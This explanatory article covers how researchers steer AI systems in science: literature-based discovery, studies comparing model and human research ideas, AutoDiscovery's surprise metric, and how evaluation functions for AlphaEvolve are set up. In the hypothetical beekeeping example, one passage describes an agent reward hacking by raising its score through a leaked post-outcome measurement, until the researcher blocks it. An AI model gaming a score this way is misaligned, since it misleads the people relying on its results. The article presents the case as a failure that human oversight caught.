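# How experts steer AI in scientific research, and what can go wrong

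## What steering means and where a person can intervene

In research that uses artificial intelligence (AI), steering means the human choices that change what an AI system explores. Scientists now give open research problems to language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce text, code and plans in response to instructions. The models suggest leads to follow up, such as a hypothesis, a link between two findings or a proposed experiment, and they produce far more leads than a laboratory can test. A person has to choose the problem, put it into words, change course when the search goes wrong, and decide which leads deserve time and money.

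The problem of having too many leads to follow up is older than language models. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago and not a physician, proposed without running an experiment that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, in which cold shuts off the blood supply to the fingers. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later search tool, describes how he reached the idea. Articles on Raynaud's led him to a few reports that patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red cells. He then searched the literature on blood and found articles showing that dietary fish oil made blood thinner and red cells more flexible. None of these articles mentioned Raynaud's. According to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, he did this by hand, going through titles.

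One body of articles linked fish oil (A) to the condition of the blood (B), and another linked the condition of the blood to Raynaud's disease (C), but nobody had linked fish oil to Raynaud's disease. This pattern is called the A-B-C model, and the field that grew out of it is called literature-based discovery. In *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) looked for pairs of literatures whose arguments formed a chain, but which did not cite each other and were never cited together by anyone else. They treated such a chain as a sign of a connection that might be worth investigating, not as proof.

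In a later trial, reported in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989) gave 32 patients 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. After six weeks on fish oil, the median time before cold brought on an attack had risen from about 31 minutes to about 46. The benefit appeared only in patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying cause, not in those who had it alongside another illness. Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, took an early report of the trial as support for his method. That seems fair, though the trial measured pressure and blood flow in the fingers, so it doesn't show whether thinner blood was the reason. The trial also took 17 weeks, and nobody could run one for every A-C link that a library might contain.

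### Why links outnumber papers

Swanson and Smalheiser saw that a literature can grow only about as fast as the community that writes it, while the possible combinations of its parts grow much faster. Doubling the number of topics from 1,000 to 2,000 roughly quadruples the number of pairs, from 499,500 to 1,999,000. Most pairs share no linking topic B, but a popular B can connect many of them. If 100 topics each have a published link to blood viscosity, they form up to 4,950 pairs among themselves, and a single new article that ties one more topic to viscosity can add 100 candidates. Small and Garfield (1989), in a letter under the same title as Swanson's, suggested looking for longer paths of the form A-B1-B2-C. They granted that this would multiply the hypotheses, but thought the variety might be a good thing.

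In *Quantifying and filtering knowledge generated by literature based discovery*, Preiss and Stevenson (2017) used software to extract relations between medical terms from articles listed up to the end of 2005. They generated every pair of terms A and C linked through one intermediate term, then checked which pairs appeared in articles from the following ten years. With synonyms merged and nothing else removed, the software produced just over a billion pairs, and about one in 2,000 later appeared in print. The best filter dropped links between terms that both already had a great many connections. It left 131 million pairs and raised the share to about one in 600, but it also discarded more than half of the pairs that later appeared.

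Those fractions give a rough idea of the base rate, the share of all leads that are good before any filtering. They are rough because some sound links were still undiscovered in 2015, and others were too obvious to publish. Publication is also a weak test of whether a lead is good.

The same software did badly on the founding example, the link between Raynaud's disease and fish oil. When it was given articles from 1960 to 1985, with synonyms merged, the only connecting terms it found were "operating theatre" and "set of teeth". Preiss and Stevenson blame missed synonyms and a failure to extract the statements about blood.

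The early tools relied on human judgement. Swanson and Smalheiser's program, ARROWSMITH, listed the words that two sets of article titles had in common. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* (Bekhuis, 2006) describes its filters: a hand-compiled list of several thousand words to ignore, a cut-off based on how often a term occurred, and limits to categories such as "dietary factor". An expert, here meaning a specialist in the field under study rather than in AI, then read what was left. Swanson and Smalheiser held that recognising a meaningful link took a high level of expertise. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* (Kastrin, Cestnik and Lavrač, 2025) counts this dependence on experts as a barrier because it slows the work and does not scale.

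### What language models and agents add

The older tools mostly predicted that two concepts belong together. A language model can write out the whole hypothesis, with a mechanism and a suggested test, and Kastrin and colleagues regard this richer context as a gain over pairs of terms. It can also make weak links harder to spot. A reader can easily reject "operating theatre" as a link between fish oil and cold fingers, but a model can write a smooth paragraph for a weak link as easily as for a strong one.

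Fluent ideas sometimes interest experts. The physicist Mario Krenn asked more than 100 colleagues to rate personalized research ideas that an AI system had generated for them. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* reported in 2025 that most ideas got the lowest mark on a five-point scale and about a quarter got one of the top two. That share isn't comparable to the one in 600, because Krenn's colleagues rated how much the ideas interested them, before anyone had tested them.

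An agent is a language model set up to act over many steps, for example by searching papers, running code and reading the results. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) describes the most advanced level as an agent that forms hypotheses, designs and runs experiments, and revises its ideas based on the results, while a human sets broad directions and checks the discoveries. How much of this an agent can do depends on the test. It could reanalyse existing records of Raynaud's patients in an afternoon, but it would need a clinic, consent and a budget to give 32 people fish oil for three months. Agents therefore reduce the number of untested leads most in fields where a computer can do the testing.

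### Two loops and four points of intervention

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study of mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, divides this kind of research into two loops. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs by repeatedly varying and scoring them. In the inner loop, the system generates, runs and evaluates thousands of candidates, sometimes for days. In the outer loop, the expert sets the goal and constraints, interprets the results, and starts again.

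*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) uses the terms "inner loop" and "outer loop" a little differently. Its inner loop tests one hypothesis and its outer loop moves on to the next. In "automatic" mode, software runs both loops. In the alternative mode, a scientist selects, edits and refines the hypotheses before the system tests them. Designers therefore decide whether a person has a place in the outer loop, and a research group can give that place up. From here on, "outer loop" means the person's cycle.

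An expert can intervene in an AI's research at four points: choosing the question, stating it, redirecting the run, and filtering the results. In a hypothetical case that illustrates all four, a bee researcher has ten years of records from 300 hives in two neighbouring valleys, and an agent that can analyse them.

*Choosing the question.* She could ask about honey yields or swarming, but she asks why colonies in the eastern valley survive the winter more often, because she has worked in both valleys and the usual explanations don't seem to her to fit. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao, 2026) borrows a distinction from Herbert Simon that applies to her decision. A well-structured problem comes with a clear goal and a test of success, whereas someone has to formulate an ill-structured problem first.

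The historian Cohen (2026), in *Can AI Prompt Us to Ask New Questions?*, gives the example of Benoît Mandelbrot, who asked in 1967 how long the coast of Britain is. The answer depends on the length of the ruler, and this insight led to a new geometry. Cohen doubts that a model trained on everything in print before 1967 would have been curious about the coast, and regards current chatbots as machines for answering questions. This view mostly fits how people use chatbots, but it overstates the technology's limits, since DiscoveryAgent's automatic mode proposes its own next hypothesis. However, *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) observes that humans still choose the problems that models work on.

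A researcher can intervene when stating the question. An agent can't score answers to "Why do colonies survive?", so she defines survival as a living queen on 1 April, lists the records the agent may use, and asks for factors that predict survival in two winters whose data she has held back. She has now written an evaluation function, a program that scores each candidate so that the search can compare them.

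*Redirecting the run.* On the second day the score jumps. The agent has found that a hive's weight in March predicts almost perfectly whether the colony is alive. The researcher sees at once that this is because a dead colony stops eating its stores, so its hive stays heavy. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score's designer wanted. Someone who knew the software but not bees might well have been pleased with the result. She bars the agent from using any measurement taken after 1 November and restarts the search.

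*Filtering the results.* The run ends with forty leads. The top lead is that colonies with fewer parasitic mites in autumn survive better, which is almost certainly true, but every beekeeper already knows it. Further down, another lead suggests that late-flowering ivy in the eastern valley supplies pollen when the winter bees are developing. One near the bottom, about local magnetic fields, would take years to check. The researcher decides to test the ivy lead by moving twenty hives next to ivy and twenty away from it. Although this search has ended, her choice steers what the model explores next, because the next run will start from ivy.

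### True ideas and ideas worth pursuing

The bee researcher passed over the lead most likely to be true because she was judging pursuitworthiness, which is whether an idea deserves time and money now. In *Scientific Promise*, the philosopher Fischer (2026) traces the concept to Larry Laudan, who in 1977 distinguished accepting a theory (treating it as if it were true) from pursuing it (choosing to work on it). Laudan needed the distinction because a new theory nearly always has less evidence behind it than its established rivals. If scientists worked only on the best-supported theory, they would never collect the evidence a new one needs.

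Fischer's examples show that an idea can be worth pursuing well before it is fit to accept, and that an accepted result can leave little to pursue. Barry Marshall and Robert Warren's suggestion that bacteria cause stomach ulcers was worth pursuing even when most research favoured acid as the cause. The mathematician David Hilbert solved long-standing problems in the theory of invariants, and his success closed a line of research. The discovery of DNA's structure also solved an old problem, but it opened a new field by suggesting how genetic material copies itself.

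Recognising promise in advance is harder. Laudan's rule was to follow whichever line of research is solving problems fastest. Fischer objects that a new idea has no record to judge, and that a past record may not continue. Physicists have found no new fundamental particle since the Higgs boson in 2012, for example, but that does not settle whether a larger collider would find one. Other philosophers have added signs of future promise, such as an analogy with something well understood that still has unexplored parts. Fischer emphasises experiments, and favours those with a clear signal and a simple design. The ivy test does well by that standard. It may be less worth pursuing for a colleague who has no hives to move, since a project can be worthwhile for a field but not for everyone in it.

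The choice of which hypotheses to test also depends on cost. Ting and colleagues quote the philosopher C. S. Peirce, who argued that there are so many hypotheses, and they are so expensive to verify, that economy must override every other consideration. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) also separates importance and feasibility from probability, and recommends holding some likely, modest ideas alongside some unlikely ones with large consequences. As a made-up example, suppose one lead has a 60 percent chance of yielding a result worth 1 unit, and another has a 5 percent chance of yielding one worth 50. Their expected values are 0.6 and 2.5, so the second is the better choice if both cost the same to test. If the second costs five times as much, it returns only 0.5 for the same spending that returns 0.6 on the first, so the first is better.

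In real research, nobody knows the 5 percent or the 50 percent with much confidence. The effort required is also changing, because AI reduces it far more for some kinds of work than for others. Ting and colleagues worry that if scientists don't state their criteria, they will drift towards choosing what AI makes easy.

Research taste is skill at judging which problems, experiments and methods are worth the effort. Taste belongs to the person or model doing the judging, whereas pursuitworthiness is a property of the idea being judged. *rTaste* (2026) stresses that the judgement has to come before the outcome is known. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) define taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. However, their test fixes the problem beforehand and measures only the experimental part, so a model could score well without choosing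 a problem itself.

Taste is also hard to check, in people as much as in models. If the bee researcher had turned down the ivy lead, she would probably never have learned whether that was a mistake.

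## What models propose when nobody directs them

The bee researcher chose her question before the agent started work. She could instead have given it her records, or a folder of papers about bees, and asked it for something worth studying. Several groups have run experiments like this with language models. The models' ideas usually read well, but their quality is harder to judge, because the rating an idea gets before anyone tries it poorly predicts how it turns out.

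### Model ideas before and after the work is done

The best-known test, by Si, Hashimoto and Yang, has two parts and is described in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025). In the first part, an earlier study, they compared research ideas from specialists in natural language processing (the branch of AI that deals with text) with ideas from a model. Reviewers who did not know which were which rated the model's ideas as more novel and, on average, also as more exciting and more likely to work. The model's ideas came from an agent that retrieved papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

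For the follow-up, Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea, 24 from the model and 19 from human experts. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. A new set of reviewers then scored the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

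| Average score (1–10) | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The model ideas fell further than the human ideas on all four scores, and this is unlikely to be due to chance. The human ideas led after execution, but none of the differences at that point is statistically significant when each idea counts once. So the study shows that the model's advantage disappeared, but not whether the human ideas were better.

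A likely reason for the fall is that reviewers who saw only the ideas had to guess at the results, and their guesses about the model's ideas were too generous. Reviewers of the finished projects could read the results. Among the model's ideas, the ones that seemed more exciting beforehand even tended to seem less exciting afterwards, though 24 ideas are too few to establish a pattern. Careless execution probably doesn't explain the fall. People spent less time on the model's ideas (94 hours against 113), but reviewers gave both groups of projects nearly the same marks for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now old, and every project was in a single field.

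### Bridge ideas

Ratings like these assess one idea at a time. Someone who reads a hundred model ideas in a row may also notice how alike they are. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) measured this similarity using 11,683 published papers, about half from machine learning conferences and half from the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, a language model extracted the central idea and identified the earlier papers that had most directly shaped it, about six on average. Nine models then each proposed one new idea based on the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers, giving nine model ideas to compare with each human idea.

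GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine models, sorted all the ideas into seven kinds by motive, such as an unexplained result, a missing measurement or a high cost. Two of the researchers checked 150 of its labels and mostly agreed with them. One kind, the bridge idea, mainly aims to connect two previously separate bodies of work. Bridge ideas made up 12.1 percent of the human ideas and 47.1 to 64.2 percent of each model's. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5.1 percent of the human ideas and 22.5 to 38.7 percent of each model's.

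To express the whole difference between two mixtures as one number, Chen and colleagues use total variation distance. It is half the sum of the differences between the shares:

TVD = ½ Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|

Here P(c) and Q(c) are the shares of label c in the two mixtures. Suppose human ideas are 10 percent bridges, 50 percent explanations and 40 percent measurements, while a model's are 50, 30 and 20 percent. The differences are 40, 20 and 20 points. They add up to 80, and half of that is 40, so the distance is 0.40. This means that 40 of every 100 model ideas would need a different label to reproduce the human mixture. (The halving is there because each relabelled idea leaves one kind and joins another, and would otherwise count twice.)

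The real distances for motive ranged from 0.348 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.521 for GPT-OSS-120B. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a distance of 0.400. Its share of bridge ideas was 40 percentage points higher than the human share, and this excess accounts for nearly all of its distance.

The prompt itself may have encouraged the models to connect papers, since it gave them six papers, requested one idea, and asked them to "synthesize" the research gap. Chen and colleagues replaced such wording with neutral verbs and ran two models again. Bridge ideas fell from 5,807 to 5,247 for Qwen3-8B but rose from 6,094 to 6,368 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the choice of verb matters little. The task may still have encouraged connections, though, because the models still had to produce one idea from a bundle of papers.

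Both models proposed more bridges when they worked from summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts. Extended reasoning also raised the share of bridges, from 49.7 to 71.1 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2 to 59.1 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. However, a different comparison found that reasoning models' ideas were as varied as human authors'.

Chen and colleagues also compared how the ideas work by having a model reduce each one to a sentence and then comparing the main verbs. "Integrate" was the main verb in 34 percent of the model sentences and 2 percent of the human ones. People more often proposed to "replace" something (9 percent of human sentences against 1 percent of model sentences) or to "decouple" two things that earlier work had mixed together (2.3 percent against 0.2). When two models worked from the same papers, their ideas also resembled each other more than either resembled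 the human idea.

This is good evidence of a template, but it doesn't show where the template comes from, since a model that took its task to be "connect these" would also write "integrate". The form of the task can't be the whole cause, because the same task gave very different rates in different fields. In machine learning, bridges made up 59 to 82 percent of ideas across the nine models, compared with 14 percent for people. In *Nature Communications*, the range was 24 to 54 percent, compared with 10 percent for people. The human authors also weren't limited to six abstracts, since researchers draw on failed experiments, reviewers' complaints and years of work in a field, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A researcher who gives a model some papers and no further direction, as many do, should probably expect about half the ideas to be bridges.

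A bridge can be an excellent idea, as Swanson's proposal about fish oil was. But the older search tools showed that bridges are easy to generate in huge numbers. Models also leave out other kinds of ideas, including null hypotheses, which predict that an effect others expect is absent.

### What the research community did next

The objection about the bundle of papers does not apply to an agent that chooses its own reading. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) let agents search between 30,000 and 95,000 papers per field, all published by the end of 2025, and write research proposals. They then compared the proposals with papers published in the same fields in 2026. The study covers six models, four fields and more than 90,000 proposals.

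The comparison covers citations and ideas. For citations, it divides the number of sources that a proposal and a paper share by the total number of distinct sources they cite. It matches each proposal with its closest paper and each paper with its closest proposal, then combines the averages so that a set of proposals scores well only if it both resembles the field and covers it. For ideas, an LLM judge (a language model that rates or compares ideas in place of a person) checks for agreement on five points: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Agreement counts for more on points where papers rarely agree.

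Zhong and colleagues scored the 2026 papers against one another in the same way and called the result the human level. The agents reached about 26 percent of that level on citations and 18 percent on ideas. The human level is low because researchers mostly do different things. In code generation, for instance, the 2026 papers matched one another on 11 percent of the weighted points, so an agent at 18 percent of that level would match them on about 2 percent.

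Agents were most like people in the problems they chose and less like them in how they approached those problems. One group of researchers in 2026 wanted to adapt a world model, which predicts how an environment will change, to new conditions without losing what it had learned. They froze the model and trained small additions to it. An agent proposed the same problem for the same reason, but its solution left the network unchanged and looked up stored observations instead. This may be a reasonable idea, but it fits a common pattern in the examples that Zhong and colleagues give, in which people change the mechanism and the agent adds components around it.

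Part of the gap comes from the comparison itself. Each human paper could be matched with any of up to 5,188 others, whereas a standard set of proposals had only 300. Zhong and colleagues enlarged some sets to the size of the human one, up to 17 times larger, and the scores rose only a little before levelling off. The human authors could also read about and react to events in 2026 that the agents couldn't see, and enlarging the sets doesn't correct for that difference.

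A more basic worry is that the score rewards conformity, when the best idea might be one that nobody else has. An agent that proposed bacteria as the cause of stomach ulcers before Marshall and Warren did would have matched almost nothing published the following year. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked eleven experienced reviewers to rate 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without knowing the source. Half of the proposals had no matching paper, and half of the papers had no matching proposal.

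Reviewers rated the unmatched proposals lower than the matched ones, at 47 out of 100 against 54 for expected success and 61 against 66 for feasibility. This suggests that the unmatched proposals were not overlooked opportunities. Among the human papers the order was reversed, with 72 for expected success when no proposal matched and 69 when one did, so reviewers did not mark down work simply for being unusual. Prejudice against machine-written text does not easily explain the pattern either, because reviewers suspected that 86 percent of both the matched and the unmatched proposals came from AI.

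That answers the objection for the proposals as a group, with two reservations. Expected success is still a guess, and the experience of Si and colleagues gives reason to distrust such guesses. The overall ratings of matched and unmatched proposals also hardly differed (39 and 38). The score fails as a ranking of models, too. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas and got the lowest ratings, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched among the fewest and got the highest. DeepSeek's proposals were rated above the human papers on soundness and contribution, but below them on feasibility and expected success.

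All four fields are in computing: machine learning systems, code generation, world models and automated research. Papers in these fields can follow an idea within months, so a test based on the next year's papers suits them. The gap may be different in a field where experiments take a decade, and the smaller differences that Chen and colleagues found in *Nature Communications* are a reason not to assume the 18 percent figure applies there.

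### Searching data for surprises

In these studies the models wrote ideas but did not test them. AutoDiscovery, a system from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), does both. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported at the system's public launch that it starts with data instead of a question. It therefore needs its own rule for deciding what to examine next, and its designers chose surprise as the criterion.

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, define surprise by how much a result changes a language model's opinion. The system writes a hypothesis and asks the model n times whether it is true. It then writes and runs code to test the hypothesis on the data, shows the model the result, and asks another n times. If k of the answers were "true" before the test and m were "true" after it, the two states of opinion are

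prior = Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

posterior = Beta(1 + k + m, 1 + (n − k) + (n − m))

A Beta distribution describes uncertainty about a probability, here the probability that the data support the hypothesis. Its mean is the first number divided by the sum of both. Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior to the posterior, a measure that is zero when the two are identical and grows as they separate:

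surprise = D(posterior ‖ prior) = ∫ posterior(θ) · ln[posterior(θ) / prior(θ)] dθ

The score counts only if the mean crosses 0.5, so that the model has changed its mind and not just become more confident.

The bee records can again serve as an example, this time with invented model answers. For the hypothesis that colonies near ivy survive the winter more often, the model outputs "true" 2 times out of 10 before seeing the analysis. The prior is Beta(3, 9), with a mean of 0.25. After seeing the analysis, the model outputs "true" 9 times out of 10, so the posterior is Beta(12, 10), with a mean of 0.55. Because the mean has crossed 0.5, the hypothesis gets a surprise score, which is about 2.4. For the hypothesis that colonies with fewer mites survive better, the model outputs "true" 8 times out of 10 before the analysis and 10 times after it. The mean rises from 0.75 to 0.86 without crossing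 0.5, so this hypothesis, which beekeepers already know, scores zero and is discarded.

AutoDiscovery uses these scores to steer its own search. Each tested hypothesis can lead to new ones, which form branches of a tree. The search favors branches that have produced many surprises, but gives a bonus to branches it has rarely visited. Across 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses each, this method found 5 to 29 percent more surprises than other search methods.

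Raters with master's degrees or doctorates in science and engineering were surprised by 67 percent of the results selected using Bayesian surprise. When the search instead rewarded hypotheses that the model simply called surprising, the share was 11 percent. But the raters scored the results of the two searches about the same on interest and usefulness.

Some of the surprises are also repeats. The original rule compares every result with the model's opinion at the start of the run, so even after the run has found the ivy result, a hypothesis about ivy and spring honey can score as a new surprise. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) gave the model related earlier findings before asking for its opinion. In runs of 200 hypotheses, the average number of surprises fell from 85 to 53. Experts in neuroscience and social science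 reviewed a sample and judged that earlier findings had already suggested between a quarter and a third of the supposed surprises.

The clearest example of surprising results that weren't useful comes from medicine. In *Surprisal-based large language models reveal immunologic insights in lobular breast cancer*, Majumder, Linak and colleagues ran AutoDiscovery on records of 1,097 breast cancer patients, giving it a description of the data but no guidance from a clinician. It tested 100 hypotheses at about 19 cents each. After the analysis, 27 looked more likely than the model had first estimated, but the researchers judged none of these clinically useful.

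Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026) describes the same problem. Some hypotheses looked statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense without an expert's context. This can happen because the formula uses only a model's opinion and a dataset, and leaves out how the data came about and what a doctor could do with the answer. Suppose the researcher numbered her hives in order of purchase, and the newer ones survive better because they have better insulation. The model would not expect hives with higher numbers to survive better, but the records might strongly support it. The hypothesis would then count as very surprising, even though it would be worthless as a lead.

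The kind of data also affects the quality of the hypotheses. Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* describes University of Washington students who ran the system on 24,000 simulated nuclear reactor configurations. About half the hypotheses were illogical and none was worth pursuing, whereas a dataset of real reactor measurements gave about 15 possible leads. The students attributed the difference to the system judging surprise against expectations about the real world, which the simulated numbers did not fit.

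At Providence, a breast cancer specialist then spent about four hours writing short notes on the leads from the unguided run. A new run of 500 hypotheses started from those notes and produced 108 positive results. One suggested that lobular tumours, a less common type, show more immune activity than doctors had assumed. The same difference, though small, appeared in a separate group of patients.

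Majumder and colleagues credit the notes, and they may be right, but the guided run was also five times as long. They followed up one lead out of 108 positive results. If useful leads turn up at that rate with or without notes, a run with 27 positive results would find none about 78 percent of the time. A second unguided run of 500 would have made a fairer comparison. The specialist's field was immunotherapy, so the notes may well have steered the search towards the kind of lead it found. If so, the steering worked as intended, but another specialist's notes might have led to something different.

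### Questions judged by later astronomy

Later research sometimes shows whether a question was worth asking. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, used later research to test questions about the atmospheres of planets outside the solar system. Each method for generating questions could use only papers published by the end of 2020. For each question, an LLM judge then read the closest matches from the literature of 2021 to 2026 and decided whether later research had taken up the question, whether it had answered it, and whether it had refuted its premise.

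A refuted premise counts as a success. One question in a smaller trial asked whether the strikingly low amount of water reported for the planet HD 209458 b was real or a product of the analysis. Three later studies found an amount close to that of the Sun, so the question had pointed at a mistake. (People who knew the later literature had edited its wording beforehand, which weakens it as a prediction.)

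The larger comparison used 125 questions per method. In one method, GPT-4.1 read a sample of abstracts and proposed the most valuable open questions. In another, a simple program with no language model looked for pairs of abstracts that disagreed about the same planet, such as when one reported a gas that the other did not find. Either GPT-4.1 or a fixed template then turned each disagreement into a question. As a low baseline, Mao picked papers at random and asked whether each paper's main result would hold up.

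| Source of the question | Taken up later | Answered | Premise refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 96% | 15% | 0% |
| Disagreement, worded by model | 74% | 39% | 13% |
| Disagreement, fixed template | 77% | 25% | 2% |
| Random paper, fixed template | 73% | 11% | 0% |

On its own, the model identified the topics astronomers would be working on, but its questions were broad. Only 5 percent named a particular planet or star, and later research answered the model's questions barely more often than the random ones. GPT-4.1's training data ran into 2024 and included much of the "future" literature, but this unfair advantage seems to have helped little. When Mao moved the cutoff to 2024, so that the answers came after the training data, the share of the model's questions that were answered stayed about the same.

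The test favours narrow questions. A question about one gas on one planet can get an answer in five years, while a broad question may be more important and stay open for decades. The labels are also unreliable. Two human readers who labelled 90 of the questions agreed only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the percentages deserve little weight. A more reliable result is that the disagreement questions worded by GPT-4.1 were answered more often than the model's own, according to all three LLM judges. The fixed-template questions did better than the model's own under only one judge, because the other two marked no question in either of those groups as answered.

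The same model did far better when it was given a specific disagreement than when it had to find a problem itself. A program found the disagreements, but a person had decided that it should look for conflicting reports about one planet. Like the oncologist's notes, that decision was a form of steering, and it came before the model wrote anything. Mao has since frozen 200 new questions to compare with the literature of 2027 to 2030, which no current model can have read.

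## Stating a problem so that a model can search it

Mao's program could search astronomy papers for disagreements only because Mao had first defined what counted as one. An expert who wants a machine to search for an answer nearly always has to state the problem in a form the machine can search. If the problem is stated badly, the search can be useless no matter how much computing power it uses.

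The most detailed account of this work is the AlphaEvolve study by Bäuerle and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They gave 11 mathematicians access to AlphaEvolve for three months. The mathematicians chose their own problems in combinatorics, geometry and probability, and created more than 2,300 experiments, about 200 each. The researchers interviewed them, read their messages to the developers, and logged how they set up each experiment.

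### What the expert supplies

A user of AlphaEvolve supplies three things. The *problem statement* describes the goal in ordinary language and becomes part of the instructions to the language model. The *starting program* is a first attempt at a solution, usually a naive one. The *evaluation function* runs and scores every new program, and AlphaEvolve cannot change this function.

The search then works rather like selective breeding. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps a population of programs, picks some of the better-scoring ones and passes them to a language model, which writes altered versions. The evaluation function scores these, the best ones join the population, and the cycle repeats. The evaluation function identifies good answers, so the language model doesn't have to.

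*Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues, 2026) gives a full account of one such search. The researchers wanted pairs of permutations (reorderings of the numbers 1 to n) with the largest possible value of a quantity called the d-invariant. A computer can quickly calculate it for any one pair, but even for n = 10 there are about 13 trillion pairs. In their problem statement, they explained how to write a permutation, gave the best value they knew (roughly 2n), and asked for a general construction. Their evaluation function averaged the d-invariant over every n from 10 to 50.

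AlphaEvolve evaluated 3,000 to 5,000 programs overnight, using about $70 of language model output at public prices. It produced a construction that eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of n as n grows. For n = 32, the new construction gives 80, up from 60 with the earlier one. The mathematicians worked out within days why it succeeded, and proved the result for every n that is a power of 2.

Even this successful set-up had a flaw. The idea behind the construction is simplest when n is a power of 2, and only two of the 41 test sizes (16 and 32) are. Programs using the idea had appeared earlier in the run, but they scored badly on the other sizes and dropped out of the search. Ellenberg and colleagues already knew that the largest possible d-invariant never falls as n grows, so they could have let a program's result for 16 count for the larger sizes too. That would have kept the early programs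 in the search. The flaw didn't matter in the end, because the search found the idea again in a program that handled the other sizes.

The starting program can also make a search less effective. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), on using AI to improve computer systems, reports that a search starting from a weak program wastes effort on trivial repairs, while a very strong one can limit the search to small adjustments. On one problem, starting from a simple greedy rule led to a better result than starting from a stronger policy. The paper recommends starting from three to five different programs.

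### When a sound goal makes a poor search

The kissing number is the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions it is 12. In 11 dimensions it is known only to lie between 593 and 868. "Find a larger arrangement in 11 dimensions" is a clear mathematical goal but a poor instruction for AlphaEvolve.

Searching is slow and expensive if the language model has to write down each arrangement itself, because every attempt requires a call to the model. Experienced users got better results by asking for a program that searches for arrangements. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best arrangement so far, and a single call can start a search through millions of candidates. Both Bäuerle and colleagues and Georgiev and colleagues report this from experience and give no controlled comparison.

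The other problem is the score. An arrangement of 593 spheres with one slight overlap is just as invalid as one with a hundred overlaps, so a score that only counts valid arrangements treats them alike. Georgiev and colleagues instead fixed the number of spheres and measured the overlap. Two touching spheres of radius 1 have centres 2 apart, so a pair whose centres are a shorter distance d apart gets a penalty of 2 − d:

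loss = Σ max(0, 2 − d)

The loss adds up the overlap between every pair of spheres. Centres 1.9 apart add 0.1 and centres 1.5 apart add 0.5, so any small shift that reduces the total overlap improves the score. An arrangement is valid when the loss is zero. With 593 spheres, the loss came so close to zero that a mathematical argument could turn the result into an exact arrangement, which raised the record from 592.

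Asking a model for a search procedure tends to produce an object that is hard to explain. That is fine for someone who only wants to set a record, but Ellenberg and colleagues wanted a rule that would hold for every n, so their prompt told the model not to rely on a general-purpose search.

### Giving the search a direction

An ordinary cube has 12 edges, and three flat cuts through its middle, one for each direction, slice all of them. Mathematicians ask how few such cuts, called hyperplanes, are needed to slice every edge of a higher-dimensional cube. One of the 11 mathematicians appears to have been working on this problem when the search got no further than the easy answers. A member of the AlphaEvolve team blamed a sparse reward, meaning a score that changes too rarely to guide the search.

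A score can fail to distinguish a near miss from a poor attempt. *Improved Upper Bounds for Slicing the Hypercube* (Soiffer, Itty and colleagues, 2026) reports that six hyperplanes can slice all 448 edges of a seven-dimensional cube, while the best known set of five slices 440. As of February 2026, nobody knew whether five could slice every edge. Suppose the score is the number of hyperplanes, and the evaluation function rejects any set that misses an edge. It then rejects both a set of five that misses 8 edges and a set of five that misses 148, so the search gets no information that the first is closer to a solution.

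The mathematician suggested partial credit, and the discussion led to a penalty for missed edges. A simple version is

cost = k + p × m

where k is the number of hyperplanes, m is the number of missed edges, p is the penalty for each one, and a lower cost is better. The table compares two penalties with the original score. The last set is the discovery the search is meant to make, if it exists.

| Set of hyperplanes | Missed edges | Count only | Cost, p = 0.01 | Cost, p = 2 |
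|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six, complete | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Five, poor | 148 | rejected | 6.48 | 301 |
| Five, best known | 8 | rejected | 5.08 | 21 |
| Four, best known | 38 | rejected | 4.38 | 80 |
| Five, complete | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

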